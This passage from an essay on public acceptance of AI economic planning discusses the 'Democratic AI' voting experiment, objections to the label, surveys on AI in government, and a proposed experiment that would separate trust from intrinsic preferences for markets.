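The own-returns rule is the closest to a market, since each player gets back exactly what their own investment produces. The relative-contributions rule was the hardest to beat, but it has a weakness when players start with unequal amounts. If one player has 10 coins, the other three have 4 each, and everyone invests everything, the 22 coins grow to 35.2 and each player gets 8.8. The richest player loses 1.2 coins and would do better to keep her 10. If she does, the others get only 6.4 each.

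The AI's rule was similar to relative contributions, but it gave almost nothing back to players who put in less than about half of their coins. It was also better at keeping the richest player investing than the rule trained on selfish players, which favoured the poorer players so heavily that the richest stopped contributing and everyone did worse. The three poorer players were a majority, but a rule that seemed to benefit them could still lose the vote. Similarly, the two poorer households might vote for the planner because of the consumption they expect under it, then change their minds if the richest household stopped investing.

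The AI didn't clearly win in the groups with the two most unequal starting positions, where it received 47% of the votes against relative contributions, too close to half to show which one players preferred. The human referees had trained for up to an hour, earned £2 for each vote, and could remember how players had behaved in earlier rounds, which the AI couldn't. Even so, they didn't reward poorer players enough for giving generously from the little they had.

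These votes don't show that people accept decisions by AI, because the players saw only "referee A" and "referee B" and didn't know that an AI was involved. They voted mostly for the referee they thought would leave them better off. The experiment tested whether an AI can find a rule whose results people like, leaving out any value they place on how the rule is chosen. Koster and colleagues say they don't support "AI government". They want people to decide whether to adopt any rule the AI designs, and they acknowledge that their method could help a majority at a minority's expense. In the University of Exeter's *‘Democratic AI’ makes more favoured economic policy decisions*, Oliver Hauser, one of the researchers, calls the approach "only a prototype".

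In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh object to calling this democratic. They see it as experimental economics combined with machine learning, and argue that democracy involves much more than finding the most popular policy. It also needs leaders whom voters can replace, organisations that represent different groups, and public debate in which people may change their minds. They fear that a narrow idea of democracy will make it easier for governments to hand decisions to experts and for the companies that own the technology to gain power.

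The objection to the label seems right, because the players couldn't talk to each other, propose a rule of their own or challenge the referee's reasons. It doesn't weaken the experimental result, though, and a parliament could still debate a rule that an AI suggested. The objection matters more for a survey about the planner, where 60% of respondents might accept the planner in private before hearing the other 40% explain what they would lose.

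Koster published a follow-up with another team in 2025, using a game in which players can use up a shared resource or help to sustain it. The AI planner in this game was meant to maximise the players' total return instead of their votes. It gave out more when the resource was plentiful and temporarily cut off people who gave nothing back. The researchers then studied its behaviour and wrote a simpler rule that they could explain, and players liked it better. Being able to understand a rule may therefore affect whether people accept it, even when they don't know it came from an AI.

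### Surveys about AI in government

Surveys that do mention AI find that acceptance depends heavily on the task. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults, around 70% thought AI should have at least a small role in searching for fraud in claims for government benefits, but about 60% thought it should have no role in decisions about how to govern the country. A planner does work of both kinds. Respondents might see Pigovian Max's calculation of the damage from a tonne of coal as similar to fraud detection, and its choice of how much to tax the rich as governing.

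Neither question mentioned how well the AI would perform, so we can't tell from the answers which people doubt its ability and which would object even to a perfect AI. In a British survey published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. People who objected to AI in principle would have less reason to say this, so at least some of the unease seems to be about safeguards.

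Answers also vary by country. In 2021, IE University in Spain asked people in eleven countries about giving some parliamentary seats to an AI. About half of Europeans and 75% of Chinese respondents supported the idea, while 60% of Americans opposed it. The system people grew up in and their opinion of the politicians the AI would replace may each explain part of the difference. Preferring an AI to a parliament they dislike doesn't mean people would prefer one to a market.

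Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich came closer to isolating the effect of who decides. In an experiment with 572 people, published in 2020, they described European Union decisions made by politicians alone, by AI alone, or by both together. Respondents tended to see AI as illegitimate when it decided alone. They judged the process and results about as favourably when politicians worked with AI as when politicians decided alone. This suggests that people would more readily accept a planner under a legislature than one that ruled alone. Respondents could still imagine different results under each arrangement, however, so their answers may not reflect only who decided.

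### A study that could tell the reasons apart

To separate instrumental from intrinsic valuing, a study has to hold the results fixed while changing who makes the decisions. One group of respondents could read about a market, another about a planning agency run by people, and a third about an AI planner, with each household's figures the same in all three descriptions. The human-run agency is important because respondents who accept it but reject the AI planner object to AI, while those who reject both may object to planning.

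People may not believe that such different systems would produce the same results, so the study has to test trust separately. It could ask respondents how likely they think the promised result is, and tell half of them that an independent fund will make up any shortfall. If many more people accept the planner with this guarantee, doubt was an important reason for refusing.

The size of the gain should vary as well, as it did in the kidney study. Adding trust to that study's model, a respondent accepts if

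a + p × G − (1 − p) × L > 0

where G is the promised gain, L is the loss she expects if the planner fails, and p is how likely she thinks it is to succeed. As before, a is her liking or dislike of the system itself, and everything is in per cent of her consumption. A convincing guarantee makes p equal to 1, leaving only a + G. The smallest gain she accepts with the guarantee therefore reveals a.

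Three people who all refuse a 10% gain would then give different answers:

| | 10%, no guarantee | 10%, guaranteed | 20%, guaranteed | 100%, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts the claim | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Believes it, but values market choice at 15% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Won't trade market choice for consumption | No | No | No | No |

Only the last two value the market for its own sake, and only the last would reject the planner whatever it delivered. This conclusion is tentative, because guaranteeing people's consumption doesn't protect them from political abuse. Researchers could also vary the protection against abuse, for example by telling some respondents that courts can overrule the planner and voters can dismiss it.

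A study with real money would be more convincing than a survey. Researchers could reuse the investment game and tell half the players that one referee is an AI, while the other half see the referees labelled only A and B. The rules and payouts would be the same, so any difference in the votes would come from the label. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the AI's share of the vote from 55% to 50%, they would need about 1,550 votes in each half, and more in practice because players in the same group have the same experience. The original game had no market in which players made their own bargains, so researchers could also let them trade directly with each other, with payouts adjusted to match the referee's.
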